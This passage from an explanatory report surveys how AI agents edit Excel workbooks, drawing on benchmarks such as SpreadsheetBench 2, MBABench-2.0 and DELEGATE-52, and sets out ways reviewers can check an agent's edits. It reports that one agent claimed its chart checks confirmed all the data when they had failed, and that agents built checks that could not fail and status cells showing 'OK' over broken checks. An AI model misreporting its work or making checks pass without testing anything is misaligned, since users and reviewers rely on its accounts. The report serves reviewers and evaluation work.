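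Some of these losses change how the workbook behaves. Without the macro that updates the price in Inputs!B2, for example, the sales workbook would keep using the old price. Others remove information. In *Shapes and Text in shape getting lost when saving*, a user reports that a workbook lost all the text inside its shapes. Some of the GDP.xlsx workbooks use shapes drawn over cells to mark records that need different treatment. If an agent saved one of those files with openpyxl, the marks would disappear but the numbers would stay the same, so comparing the cells before and after saving would not reveal the loss.

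The openpyxl library has improved. An older version of its documentation warned that saving removed images and charts, while the current warning names only shapes. But an object that survives saving can still change. *Pivot chart get modified after saving XLSM file*, a report by Ignacio C, describes a chart that lost two sets of buttons and the first label on its horizontal axis, but only when the file was in Excel's macro-enabled format. The report concerns version 3.0.3, so newer versions may behave differently.

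### Editing through the running program

An agent that works inside Excel avoids most of these problems. Microsoft's agent also writes code, but the code sends commands to Excel, which recalculates, updates references and saves the file. Excel can read and save its own charts, shapes and macros, so they stay in the file even if the agent never reads them.

When an agent works through an add-in, Excel saves the file, so the workbook keeps features the agent doesn't support. During its test period, Anthropic's add-in could not work with macros, validation rules or conditional formats. If it added a region to the Sales sheet, it might not extend the colour rule to the new row, but the rule and the workbook's macros would remain in the saved file.

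Using Excel's commands doesn't improve the agent's choices. An agent can overwrite a formula with a typed number as easily through Excel as through openpyxl, and Excel will save the result faithfully. The agent can also still miss the BreakClauses tab.

Code that edits workbook files directly works on computers without Excel and can process hundreds of workbooks without anyone opening them. It's a reasonable choice for building a new workbook, which has no old macros or shapes to lose. For an existing workbook that people rely on, editing through Excel itself is safer. If Excel isn't available, the agent can save under a new name, so the original still has whatever the copy lost.

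## What tests of AI systems show about their edits

Researchers test an agent's edits by giving it a workbook and a request, then comparing the file it returns with a correct version. A good agent can now make most small, clearly described changes, but even the best seldom complete a large financial workbook without a mistake.

### Small edits with side effects

Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, tested three AI products on 170 requests to edit existing spreadsheets, presentations and documents. One workbook listed California's electricity total for January as 20,705,477 megawatt-hours instead of 20,075,477. The agent had to correct the workbook, and a chart and some conclusions in a set of slides, without changing the raw records or the figures for other states and months. An attempt passed only if the agent made every necessary change and left everything else alone.

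On the 50 easiest tasks, OpenAI's Codex made all the requested changes correctly, but only 42 of its attempts passed. The other eight were workbooks in which a hidden sheet named Lists became visible. The workbooks may still have been usable, and many users wouldn't mind the change. But hidden content sometimes matters, as when reformatting revealed the contracts that Barclays had not meant to buy.

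Codex made every required change in 49 of the 70 medium tasks, but five of those attempts still failed because it also changed other parts of the files.

Each of the 50 hardest tasks involved a workbook, a presentation and a document that had to agree with one another. None of the three products' 150 attempts passed. The files may still have been useful, since the products' average scores for partial completion were between 44 and 51 out of 100, and the automatic checks may have rejected harmless differences in wording or formatting. Wu and Wu had no independent human assessment of whether the results were acceptable.

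*DocOps* (2026), a test of editing in several kinds of document, describes similar failures. Agents often lost track of hidden sheets or made edits that looked plausible in one place but broke formulas or validation rules.

### Large edits in SpreadsheetBench 2

The most detailed test of large edits is *SpreadsheetBench 2*, from June 2026. Finance professionals built complete workbooks, mostly from company reports, then removed parts of them or planted errors. The agent had to restore the missing parts, repair the errors or draw a chart.

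| Kind of task | Tasks | Average sheets | Average cells to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial modelling: complete a large model | 100 | 15.3 | 1,164.5 |
| Debugging: find and repair planted errors | 100 | 21.1 | 656.6 |
| Templates: complete a smaller workbook | 97 | 1.2 | 65.7 |
| Charts and summaries | 24 | 1.7 | 88.3 |
| All tasks | 321 | 11.8 | 593.5 |

The researchers tested eight AI models. Each could run code, view both formulas and values, and take up to 50 steps. The models had instructions not to alter cells that already held values unless the task required it.

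The test uses two scores for everything except charts. The cell score is the share of cells needing a change that end up with the right value. The task score is the share of tasks in which every cell in the workbook is right, including those the agent should leave alone.

Suppose the business asks an agent to fill in revenue, cost and profit on an empty Summary sheet. If the agent calculates profit by adding cost to revenue instead of subtracting it, two of the three target cells are right, so the cell score is 67%, but the task fails. If the agent gets all three right but accidentally renames a region on the Sales sheet, the cell score is 100% and the task still fails.

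| Model | Modelling, cell score | Modelling, task score | Debugging, cell score | Debugging, task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.69% | 34.00% | 50.38% | 12.00% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.07% | 33.00% | 39.07% | 8.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.26% | 31.00% | 41.86% | 7.00% |
| GLM-5 | 78.44% | 22.00% | 29.06% | 7.00% |

Across all 321 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest task score, at 34.89%.

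The gap between the two scores is large because a task fails if a single cell is wrong. The task scores are still much higher than they would be if errors were spread at random. If each cell had an independent 89.69% chance of being right, a task with ten cells would be fully right about 34% of the time, and a task with 1,164 cells almost never.

Claude got everything right in 34 of the 100 modelling tasks, so all its wrong cells were in the other 66. In those 66, it got 84% of the target cells right on average, which would leave about 180 wrong cells in a task of average size.

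Errors in a spreadsheet are likely to cluster, because a wrong value affects the cells that depend on it and copying a wrong formula repeats the mistake. One misunderstanding can easily cause dozens of wrong cells.

### Ten kinds of planted error

The debugging tasks contained ten kinds of error. The scores below are the share of target cells that each model got right.

| Planted error | What is wrong | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
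|---|---|---|---|
| Double counting | A total includes the same value twice | 40.3% | 56.6% |
| Hardcoded value | A formula contains a typed number instead of a reference | 39.5% | 31.3% |
| Visible error | A formula shows #REF!, #NUM! or similar | 18.4% | 22.3% |
| Inconsistent colour | Similar cells have different colours | 48.5% | 61.9% |
| Wrong average | An average covers the wrong range | 27.3% | 37.7% |
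| Link between sheets | A reference to another sheet is missing, broken or wrong | 43.7% | 44.1% |
| Faulty lookup | A lookup has the wrong range or settings | 57.6% | 48.3% |
| Wrong sign | A plus should be a minus, or the reverse | 86.6% | 20.3% |
| Relative or absolute reference | A formula goes wrong when someone copies it | 56.5% | 32.4% |
| Unit mismatch | A formula mixes units, such as thousands and millions | 45.0% | 31.9% |

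The 100 tasks cover ten kinds of error, so each percentage is based on few workbooks. Still, the two models had very different strengths. Claude repaired most of the wrong signs, while GPT-5.2 repaired few of them but did better than Claude on double counting.

Visible errors were the hardest to repair, even though Excel marks them, and no model got more than 22.3% of those cells right. The mark shows that something is wrong, but not what the formula should contain. For example, if someone deletes the price cell from the Inputs sheet, the revenue formula becomes =Sales!B8\*Inputs!#REF!, and the agent has to work out from the rest of the workbook that the missing part was a price.

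Visible errors also spread. In one sample task, #REF! filled most of a table of investment returns, including the company's projected earnings and the investors' profit. Every cell that depended on the broken reference would stay wrong until the agent repaired it.

### Why the agents failed

The researchers used an AI system to sort Claude Opus 4.6's failed attempts by main cause. The two most common causes were inspecting too little of the workbook before editing and changing the wrong cells.

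An agent made two kinds of error when it filled in six groups of empty cells in a banking workbook. First, it wrote formulas from general financial knowledge, such as dividing total equity by the number of shares to get book value per share. That definition was right, but the formulas pointed to rows that didn't match the workbook's layout. Only 3 of the 73 target cells were right. Second, the agent filled in cells that other formulas needed to be empty, which broke those formulas. One cell showed #VALUE! instead of 0.0236.

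A similar mistake in the sales workbook would be to calculate revenue by multiplying units by the cost rate in Inputs!B3 instead of the price. Revenue would then be 420.

Three other failures had different causes:

- In a model of the car repair company Monro, the agent found all three double-counting errors but repaired only two. It left the third alone because it wasn't sure it was a mistake. One balance came out as 1,259.34 instead of 1,094.14.
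- In a model of the software company Atlassian, the agent had to correct font colours. It changed a cell's value from −0.3 to 0.3 when the cell only needed blue text.
- In a chart task, three attempts to confirm that the chart was right failed or found nothing. The agent still reported that its check had confirmed all four sets of data. The chart met 3 of the 23 criteria.

The last failure matters most to someone who relies on an agent's own summary, because the agent ran checks but gave a false account of them.

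Some failures are more debatable. For the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, the agent included short-term borrowing in the debt-to-equity ratio, but the expected answer left it out. The researchers say the ratio conventionally uses only long-term borrowing, though many analysts include both. If nothing in the workbook showed which borrowing to include, the agent made a disputed modelling choice rather than an error.

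The researchers also manually tested four commercial spreadsheet products on 30 tasks. Claude for Excel scored highest, at 15.4%, but none of the products beat the leading models run in the researchers' own software.

### Correct formulas with wrong inputs

In Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), agents build the kind of financial model that junior analysts make at investment banks. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, expects each one to take a human expert at least five hours. The agent does each task in two ways:

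- **With a template**, it fills in a prepared workbook, and the score is the share of cells that match the correct version.
- **From scratch**, it designs the workbook itself, and the grading covers the numbers, the formulas and the presentation separately.

As of October 20, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with an overall score of 76.67%. When it built workbooks from scratch, it passed 89% of the formula checks but only 64% of the numerical ones. No model passed more than 69% of the numerical checks.

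A formula passes if it refers to the right cells, even if one of those cells contains a wrong number. Suppose an agent builds the sales workbook from the company's records and types a price of 25 instead of 20:

| Result | Formula | Formula check | Value shown | Correct value | Numerical check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | =Sales!B8\*Inputs!B2 | Pass | 17,500 | 14,000 | Fail |
| Cost | =B2\*Inputs!B3 | Pass | 10,500 | 8,400 | Fail |
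| Profit | =B2-B3 | Pass | 7,000 | 5,600 | Fail |

All three formulas are correct, but their values are wrong because the price cell contains a mistake. A reviewer who checked only the formulas would miss it, because finding it requires checking the price against the company's records.

A wrong input affects more cells when the formulas form a long chain. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87% on summaries of company data, where mistakes tend to stay in one place, but 70% on company valuations, which are mostly one long series of linked calculations.

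### Workbooks that other people can use

MBABench-2.0, a test Poeltl and colleagues released in autumn 2026, is harder. It contains 101 tasks in which an agent builds a financial workbook from instructions and assumptions. The researchers estimate that the longest would take an experienced person 33 hours. They tested more than 20 agents, which combined eight AI models with different software, such as Excel add-ins and coding tools.

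To pass a task, an agent must get every final answer right. It must also meet nearly all of the other criteria that apply from a list of 128, such as clear labels, stated units and formulas without typed-in numbers. The best agent, Codex running GPT-6 Astra, passed 16% of the tasks, and many agents passed none.

The strict pass rule explains only part of this result. When judged only on their final answers, the top agents solved most of the easy tasks, but the best score was 59% on tasks of medium difficulty or above and 45% on the hardest tasks.

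Poeltl and colleagues examined every attempt with wrong final answers and found five main causes:

| Cause | Share of attempts with wrong answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instructions | 44% | Paying a full month's salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgement | 28% | Comparing profit with a budget figure that leaves out some of the same income |
| Technical failure | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
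| Mistake in building the model | 11% | Including 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
| No check for plausibility | 2% | Letting the share of customers who use a product rise above 100% |

The Claude and GPT agents rarely made building mistakes or had technical failures. Misreading and poor judgement caused 85% of their failed attempts, compared with 52% for the agents based on Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen.

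This is a problem for reviewers because a misread instruction is a planning error, and people in Aurigemma and Panko's experiment were more likely to miss planning errors.

In the DayMonthYear task, for example, seven agents misread a question about how much cash the company had raised from shareholders. The answer was $26.4 million, but they reported the total balance of shareholders' capital, $933.6 million. That balance was in the spreadsheet model and was correct, so checking its formula would not have revealed the mistake.

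Agents also built checks that could not fail. One agent set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast was between the lowest and highest of those years, which is true of any average. In dozens of workbooks, an overall status cell could show "OK" when some of the checks it summarized were broken. One such formula counted cells that contained the word "FAIL", so it did not count a check that showed #VALUE!.

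The software around a model affected the pass rate much more than the final answers. The same model could be about equally accurate in two products but produce a workbook that was easier to follow in one. Workbooks made with the Excel add-ins were harder to audit than those from the same companies' web products, and often lacked sources for assumptions and notes explaining the formulas.

### The habit of hardcoding

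In several tests, agents typed a number where a formula belonged. In Wu and Wu's study, the person who ran WorkBuddy, one of the three products, reported that it gave the correct current values in one workbook but replaced an AVERAGE formula with a constant, which left a latent error.

Agents also hardcode dates. In the DayMonthYear task, Poeltl and colleagues looked at 14 agents that ran in commercial products or coding tools. Eleven of them built a spreadsheet model that users had to edit by hand to change its start date or length. One was Claude Fable 5.1, in Anthropic's Cowork product, the only agent to answer all 130 of the task's questions correctly. It failed the task because its spreadsheet model was fixed to ten years and broke when important inputs changed a lot.

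Suppose an agent adds a five-year forecast to the sales workbook and types the years 2027 to 2031 as headings. If the business postpones the forecast by a year, someone has to retype all five headings and find and update every formula that contains one of those years. If the headings and formulas referred to a start year on the Inputs sheet instead, that person would only have to change the start year.

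AI agents probably enter fixed values instead of formulas partly because they often calculate in Python, and pasting in the answer takes less work than rebuilding the calculation in the spreadsheet.

Some tests can't detect hardcoded numbers. The cell score in SpreadsheetBench 2 compares calculated values, so a typed 14,000 counts the same as a revenue formula that gives 14,000. An agent could score well and still leave many latent errors. Vals AI's formula checks are more informative. Claude Fable 5.1 failed 11% of them, but that figure also includes references to the wrong cells, so typed numbers can account for only part of it. So models do hardcode numbers, but the best ones seem to write proper formulas most of the time.

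### Damage that builds up over repeated edits

People rarely ask an agent for only one change. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) examines what happens to a file over many edits. Its test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of document, from recipes to computer code.

The test uses pairs of edits that should cancel out. In one pair, the model splits a charity's accounts into a separate file for each type of expense, then merges the files back into one list in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result is the original document. After ten such pairs, or 20 edits, the researchers measure how much of the original is intact:

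| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

Most of the damage came from a few large failures, although the averages suggest slow, steady decay. For the three strongest models, more than 80% of the damage happened in pairs of edits that lowered the score by at least 10 points. Gemini had at least one such failure in 38% of its runs.

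A model's early score is also a poor predictor of its score after many edits. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but after 20, GPT-5 scored 48% and Kimi K2.5 scored 64%.

Weaker models mostly deleted content. Stronger ones mostly altered it, which is harder to notice because the document stays about the same length.

Two of the 52 kinds of document in the test resemble workbooks: accounting, which uses lists of transactions, and one called "Spreadsheet". However, every document is plain text, so none of the tasks involved Excel's recalculation or hidden sheets.

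Laban and colleagues included both kinds among the five they used to study the effect of document length. GPT-5.4 kept about 91% of a 1,000-token document intact over 20 edits, but only 60% of a 10,000-token document, and many workbooks are even longer.

An agent working in Excel would probably do less damage, because it can change the price in Inputs!B2 without rewriting the other cells. In the main test, the model had to rewrite the whole document with each edit, so it could damage any part of it. Giving the models basic tools for editing files and running code did not help, but the researchers had left out tasks that a short program could do, such as sorting a spreadsheet.

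The three researchers work at Microsoft, whose research arm later published *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. The notes describe DELEGATE-52 as a diagnostic tool rather than a measure of overall ability, and point out that commercial systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialised tools. The average loss was less than 1% for Python code, which models handle well.

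The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to Excel agents. The pattern of rare but large failures is more likely to hold for them, because one bad sort or misplaced formula can also damage much of a workbook.

### How much newer models have improved

All the published SpreadsheetBench 2 results date from March 2026, and DELEGATE-52 tested models released up to that month. Newer models are better. Vals AI's results allow a comparison between older and newer models from the same companies:

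| Model | Overall | With a template | From scratch | Formula checks | Numerical checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.7% | 60.4% | 67.0% | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.9% | 81.4% | 70.5% | 89% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.5% | 61.8% | 66.8% | 86% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.7% | 74.8% | 69.1% | 89% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.6% | 47.2% | 57.7% | 78% | 51% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 75.2% | 79.6% | 70.8% | 88% | 62% |

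Scores rose most on tasks with a template, which are closer to editing an existing workbook. They rose much less on tasks that involve building from scratch, and the newer Claude and GPT models passed only a few more of the numerical checks than the older ones. Results for Claude Opus 4.6 would therefore be a poor guide to how well current models edit, but finished spreadsheets still often contain a wrong number.

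Vals AI has since replaced this version of the test with version 1.1, which uses a different AI model as the judge, so scores from the two versions aren't strictly comparable. Vals AI reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 76.46% on version 1.1, listed under the name Earnings Modeling Bench.

Progress on shorter tasks has been faster. The original *SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang et al.) has 912 requests from Excel forums. In October 2025 the top score was 59.25% and Copilot in Excel had 57.2%, according to Shortcut (2025), the company then in first place. By April 2026 Google had reached 70.48%. In July 2026 GRID, using Claude Sonnet 5, scored 91.25% on a set of 400 verified tasks from the same test. The two sets aren't comparable, so some of that last increase may come from the change of tasks.

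Older assessments of AI on spreadsheets can mislead. ICAEW's *the best and worst genais for spreadsheets* reports that in Thorne's 2025 tests, even the best models got only about two-thirds of the tasks right. Thorne's advice to check the results still makes sense, but that success rate is out of date.

### How strict scoring affects the results

Strict scoring makes some agents look worse than they are. In *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%*, GPT for Work reviewed its own agent's results on the 400 verified tasks and judged 370 right, 19 debatable and 11 clearly wrong. GPT for Work sells the agent, so it had a reason to be generous, but the SpreadsheetBench 2 paper also acknowledges that exact matching can reject answers equivalent to the expected one.

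The agent succeeded in more than half of the repeat attempts at seven of the 11 tasks it had clearly failed. Trying again may therefore fix a mistake, but one success doesn't show that the agent will succeed next time. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt would succeed five times in a row only 59% of the time.

Strict scoring is also reasonable for some work, because one wrong cell can make a profit figure wrong even when the other 1,163 cells are right. The task score suits a user who plans to send the workbook straight to a client, but someone who plans to check and finish it first is better served by the cell score.

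Grading errors can also make agents look better than they are. The AI judge in MBABench-2.0 agreed with human experts on 96.4% of 1,152 decisions, but missed 11% of the faults the experts found. Poeltl and colleagues therefore treat their pass rates as an upper limit on the share of acceptable workbooks.

### Finance and the missing human comparison

SpreadsheetBench 2, Vals AI's test and MBABench-2.0 all use financial workbooks. Their results may not apply to a hospital rota or a list of laboratory samples, which have fewer long chains of formulas but may rely more on colours and comments. GDP.xlsx covers 13 fields, and a test by Artificial Analysis covers 14, including weather data and project schedules, but both grade answers to questions, not edits to spreadsheets.

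The results also provide little evidence about whether agents are less reliable than people. MBABench-2.0 has no human score. Two finance professionals attempted each SpreadsheetBench 2 task without seeing the answer, but the purpose was to find faults in the tasks. The researchers dropped about 80 of the 400 original tasks and repaired 96 of the 321 they kept. Some of the repairs were to unclear or incomplete instructions, so even experts can't always tell what a spreadsheet request means.

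People would probably also score badly if one wrong cell meant failing the whole workbook. Most students who built the income forecast alone made at least one error, and Powell and colleagues' auditors found wrong results in most of the workbooks they checked. Those workbooks and tasks differed from the ones used to test agents, so the results don't show whether people or agents do better.

Agents are much faster than experts. Claude Fable 5.1 took an average of 30 minutes and cost about $16 per task on Vals AI's test, while an expert would need at least five hours. Whether that saves time overall depends on how long someone needs to find and correct the mistakes, which none of these scores measure.

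## Ways to check an AI system's edit

How long it takes to find an agent's mistake depends partly on whether the reviewer checks the edit before or after it is applied. A reviewer can reject a proposed edit before any cell changes. Once the edit is applied, the reviewer can inspect the finished formulas, but other people may already be using the results.

### Before and after an edit

A plan in words can describe both a correct edit and a faulty one. For example, "Add a row for the seventh region, with 80 units, to the Sales sheet" could mean inserting the row where the total includes it or where the total leaves it out. A suggested formula comes with a preview of its result, but the reviewer still has to work out how it will affect other cells.

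Saving a copy of the workbook before the agent starts lets a reviewer compare the new formulas and values with the ones they replaced, which are no longer on the screen after the edit.

Excel's Show Changes command, on the Review tab, lists edits going back up to 365 days, according to Microsoft's *Review the change history of your workbook with Copilot in Excel*. Edits may be missing if someone used an unsupported version of Excel or a feature that the command doesn't track. Windows Report's *Microsoft Added These New Features to Excel in May 2026* (2026) reports that Excel for the web also puts a Copilot icon beside Copilot's changes. Users can ask Copilot what it changed, but reading the list is safer, since one agent in *SpreadsheetBench 2* gave a false account of its own checks.

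Undo reverses recent edits, and Version History brings back an earlier copy of the whole workbook. Neither can recall a figure that someone has already used. Suppose the following happens in one morning:

1. At 9:00 an agent adds the seventh region but leaves it out of the total, so profit stays at 5,600.
2. At 10:00 a colleague corrects the price from 20 to 21, and profit rises to 5,880.
3. At 11:00 the manager emails that profit to the bank.
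4. At 12:00 a reviewer notices the short total and restores the version from before 9:00.

The workbook shows 5,600 again because the restored version has the old price as well as the old list of regions. The bank still has the figure of 5,880, but the correct profit is 6,552. Undoing only the agent's edit would have kept the new price. Copilot has been able to help with that since August, according to Microsoft's *What is New in Excel for August 2026* (2026), but someone would still have to write to the bank to correct its figure.

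Users may have little time to correct an edit. When a user saves Copilot's changes, everyone with access to the file can see them, including people working in it at that moment.

### Checking an edit step by step

Many people begin by looking over the results to see whether they seem reasonable. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, calls this a good way to begin but finds no evidence that it reduces errors much, or that it catches the most serious ones. Three faulty edits to the sales workbook show what more systematic checks can find:

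- **Short total.** An agent working in Excel adds the seventh region's 80 units in row 8. The total moves to Sales!B9 but is still =SUM(B2:B7), so revenue stays at 14,000 instead of rising to 15,600.
- **Wrong cell.** An agent inserts the same row with a file library. Its code corrects the total to 780 but forgets the revenue formula, which still refers to Sales!B8. That cell now holds the new region's 80 units, so revenue is 1,600.
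- **Hardcoded total.** A user of the original workbook asks for a profit margin in Summary!B5. The agent adds it but also changes the revenue formula to =700\*Inputs!B2. Revenue is still 14,000, which is correct for now.

The first step is a full recalculation, because the other checks rely on current values. In Excel, pressing Ctrl+Alt+F9 recalculates every formula in the open workbooks. In the wrong-cell edit, the saved file has no stored result for revenue, so the 1,600 appears only after recalculation. Chi and colleagues recalculated their agents' workbooks in Excel because LibreOffice lacks many of Excel's newer functions. Recalculating this way was slow enough that they built a separate queue for it.

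Next, the reviewer compares the values with those in the saved copy. In the wrong-cell edit, the fall in revenue from 14,000 to 1,600 is hard to miss. In the short-total edit, the only new number is the 80, and the total is wrong because it stayed at 700. A reviewer will notice this only by working out beforehand that the total should become 780. Because of the inserted row, a program that compares cells by address will also report that B8 changed from 700 to 80, although the total has only moved down.

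Comparing formulas exposes the hardcoded total immediately, since =Sales!B8\*Inputs!B2 has become =700\*Inputs!B2. It works less well for the other two edits because the text of the faulty formulas hasn't changed. Writing references as distances from the formula's cell helps with the short total. The original formula added the cells from six rows above it to one row above it, while the new one adds those from seven rows above to two rows above, so it skips the row immediately above.

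The reviewer can also list the changed cells that lie outside the requested area. For example, an agent asked for a profit margin has no reason to change the revenue formula. But adding a region should change revenue, cost and profit, so finding them in the list isn't evidence of an error. The comparison should also cover properties such as sheet visibility. In Wu and Wu's test, Codex made a hidden sheet visible, which a comparison of cells alone could miss because it doesn't require changing any value or formula.

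Another check is to compare totals that should agree but come from separate sources. Suppose the Summary sheet contains =B2-Sales!B8\*Inputs!B2, which should always be 0. After the short-total edit, Excel changes the reference to Sales!B9, and the result is 14,000 − 700 × 20 = 0. After the wrong-cell edit, it is 1,600 − 80 × 20 = 0. The check passes both times because it uses the same wrong number of units as the formula it checks. Delivery records showing 780 units, or invoices adding up to 15,600, would reveal the mistake.

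Finally, the reviewer can change an input in a copy of the workbook and check whether the outputs change correctly. Selling 100 more units at a price of 20 should add 2,000 to revenue. With the hardcoded total, raising any region's units by 100 leaves revenue at 14,000. With the total that omits the new region, changing that region's units has no effect. With the wrong cell reference, raising the new region's units from 80 to 180 still adds 2,000, so the reviewer finds the fault only by changing a different region.

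| Check | Short total | Wrong cell | Hardcoded total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recalculation | No | Yes, the 1,600 appears | No |
| Comparing values | Only if the reviewer expects a higher total | Yes | No |
| Comparing formulas | Only with references written as distances | Only if the reviewer knows that the total has moved | Yes |
| Changed cells outside the requested area | No | No | Yes |
| Check formula in the workbook | No | No | Not until the units change |
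| Delivery records and invoices | Yes | Yes | Not until the units change |
| Raising the last region's units | Yes | No | Yes |
| Raising the first region's units | No | Yes | Yes |
| Raising the price | No | Only if the reviewer works out the amount | No |

The workbook has nine inputs (seven regions, a price and a cost rate), so changing each one separately takes nine tests. Testing every combination of three values per input would take 19,683 tests. Panko warns that people tend to choose values that will confirm their work when they should choose ones that might reveal errors.

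Panko mainly objects to testing with inputs because there is usually no independent right answer to compare the spreadsheet's results with. Finding out what a complicated model should show may require building a second one. Reviewers can avoid part of this problem by predicting how much a result should change. For example, they can work out how much revenue 100 more units should add without knowing the correct total. But they still need to understand the business correctly. If a reviewer wrongly believes that cost is always 60% of revenue and the spreadsheet contains the same mistake, the result will change as expected and the reviewer will miss the error.

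Panko makes an exception for regression testing, in which the same inputs are entered before and after a modification and the final figures are compared. The old workbook provides the expected answers. With 200 units in the first region, profit in the sales workbook was 6,400 before the hardcoding and is 5,600 afterwards, although nobody asked for a change in how it calculates profit. The method suits edits that should not change results, such as reformatting or tidying formulas, but it doesn't detect mistakes that were already in the old workbook.

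### Automatic detectors

Excel's background error checks would probably put a small triangle on the total that leaves out a cell, because that cell holds a typed number. The formulas in the other two edits fit none of the patterns described so far, so Excel probably wouldn't mark them.

Tests of such detectors have produced very different results. Aurigemma and Panko describe a 2001 study by Nixon and O'Hara, who planted 17 errors in a company's workbook and ran four auditing programs on it. The programs' scores ranged from 27% to 84%. In Anderson's experiment, 11 tools averaged 27% on the 15 planted errors, compared with 37% for people. The tools were better than people at finding numbers stored as text (82% against 15%) but worse at noticing that a formula left out a variable (18% against 58%).

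Aurigemma and Panko tested Excel's error check and Spreadsheet Professional on the same 97 natural errors they used in their inspection experiment. Five other students, who already knew where the errors were, ran both programs and judged whether each error had a useful flag. They recorded five useful flags in 970 chances, or 0.5%. This figure is harsher than necessary because both programs mark the same cells whoever runs them. All five flags came from one student and concerned different errors, so the most generous reading is that the programs usefully flagged 5 of the 97 errors, or about 5%, compared with 56% for the human inspectors.

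By contrast, in Powell and colleagues' audit of 50 workbooks in use, a map of each workbook's formulas revealed 43% of the errors found, and Spreadsheet Professional's tests revealed another 35%. Reading the remaining formulas added only 17.8%. These are shares of the errors that the auditors found, so they are little guide to errors that both the software and the auditors missed. The students' errors were also mostly planning errors, which a program treats as normal.

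Other detectors look for a formula that differs from its neighbours. Barowy, Berger and Zorn (2018), in *ExceLint*, describe an Excel tool that does this in four steps:

1. It measures how far each formula is from the cells it uses and adds up the distances. A formula in C10 that sums C5:C9 uses cells five, four, three, two and one rows above, which makes 15.
2. It groups adjacent cells with the same pattern into rectangles. =SUM(D5:D9) in D10 also makes 15, so it belongs with C10.
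3. It looks for cells that break up a rectangle. =SUM(E5:E8) in E10 makes 14.
4. It tests whether changing the odd formula to match its neighbours would simplify the layout, and ranks the suggestions. Small differences come first, because they are more likely to be slips than deliberate choices.

ExceLint measures how mixed a layout is with normalised entropy, −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ* / log *n*, where *pᵢ* is the share of the *n* cells that are in region *i*. Ten matching formulas in a row score 0. If the last one differs, the score rises to 0.14, and correcting it returns the score to 0.

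The total and revenue formulas in the sales workbook have no similar neighbours, so this method would probably miss all three faulty edits. A larger sheet would provide more formulas to compare. For example, if column C held a second year of sales with a correct total, the short total next to it would stand out.

Barowy and colleagues tested ExceLint on 70 workbooks from the EUSES collection. The tool took a median of five seconds per workbook and, on average, found 62.1% of the errors in each. They expect the true rate to be lower, because they compared its results with their own audit, which may have missed errors.

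Across the 70 workbooks, ExceLint flagged 89 real errors and raised 223 false alarms. The average share of flags that were right was 64.1%, but workbooks where ExceLint flagged nothing were counted as 100%. There were 33 of these, and 11 of them did contain errors. In the other 37, the average was about 32%.

An older tool, CUSTODES, flagged 52 errors and raised 1,816 false alarms on the same workbooks. It is meant to find suspicious formulas in general, so some of the false alarms may still have been worth checking. At one minute per flag, a reviewer would need about 5 hours to check ExceLint's flags and 31 hours to check those from CUSTODES.

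False alarms can lead to new errors as well as waste time. Panko cites an experiment in which students who used a grammar checker made more grammatical errors than those who didn't, because they accepted bad suggestions. An agent told to remove every warning triangle could likewise extend a total that already stops at the right row.

Detectors can also affect how people search. *Spreadsheet Debugging* (Mukhtar, Hofer and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which 59 people looked for faulty formulas in a real workbook. Some had a tool that highlighted likely faults, but the researchers had added faults they knew it would miss. People with the tool tended to stop too early and overlook the faults it had not highlighted. A warning about the tool's limits made them inspect the workbook more carefully and miss fewer faults.

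### AI systems as checkers

Before each action, Microsoft's Excel agent writes small tests that define what the result should be. In a post on the agent, tmobrien explains that many spreadsheet errors are silent, so an agent that carries out a step and moves on may not notice a mistake. The post reports "double-digit accuracy improvements" from this approach but gives no exact figure.

A test can miss an error if its expected result is too vague or wrong. Checking that the total is 780 catches the short total, but checking that it is positive doesn't. If the agent misunderstands the request, its test can contain the same misunderstanding. Suppose it takes the 80 as the new region's revenue and, at a price of 20, enters four units. It then expects a total of 704, gets 704 and reports success.

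A second AI system can judge the finished workbook instead. The best-documented example is the judge in *MBABench*, which runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people with MBAs and three finance professionals spent more than 700 hours writing its grading criteria, planting errors and marking agents' work by hand. The judge's verdicts matched 92% of their 408 annotations. Its balanced accuracy, which gives sound and faulty work equal weight, was 88%.

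The researchers also planted errors in correct workbooks. The judge caught 50 of the 54, including all five hardcoded values and all six faulty ranges. It missed two colour errors and both absolute-reference errors. Absolute-reference errors are hard to judge because a missing dollar sign matters only if someone is likely to copy the formula.

The 92% figure covers alignment and borders as well as calculations. In three of the 12 workbooks with detailed results, the judge and the experts disagreed about the final calculations. The judge also had a correct solution to compare each workbook with. Someone checking an agent's new forecast has no such solution, so an AI reviewer will probably do worse in ordinary use. In SpreadsheetBench 2, where agents had to find and repair errors without being given the answer, the best agent completed 12% of the debugging tasks.

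Using one model to check another helps most if they make different mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its edits wrong and a checker catches 80% of those errors, whatever their cause. Then 2% of all edits will contain an undetected error. If the checker misreads the same requests as the agent, that share could be close to 10%.

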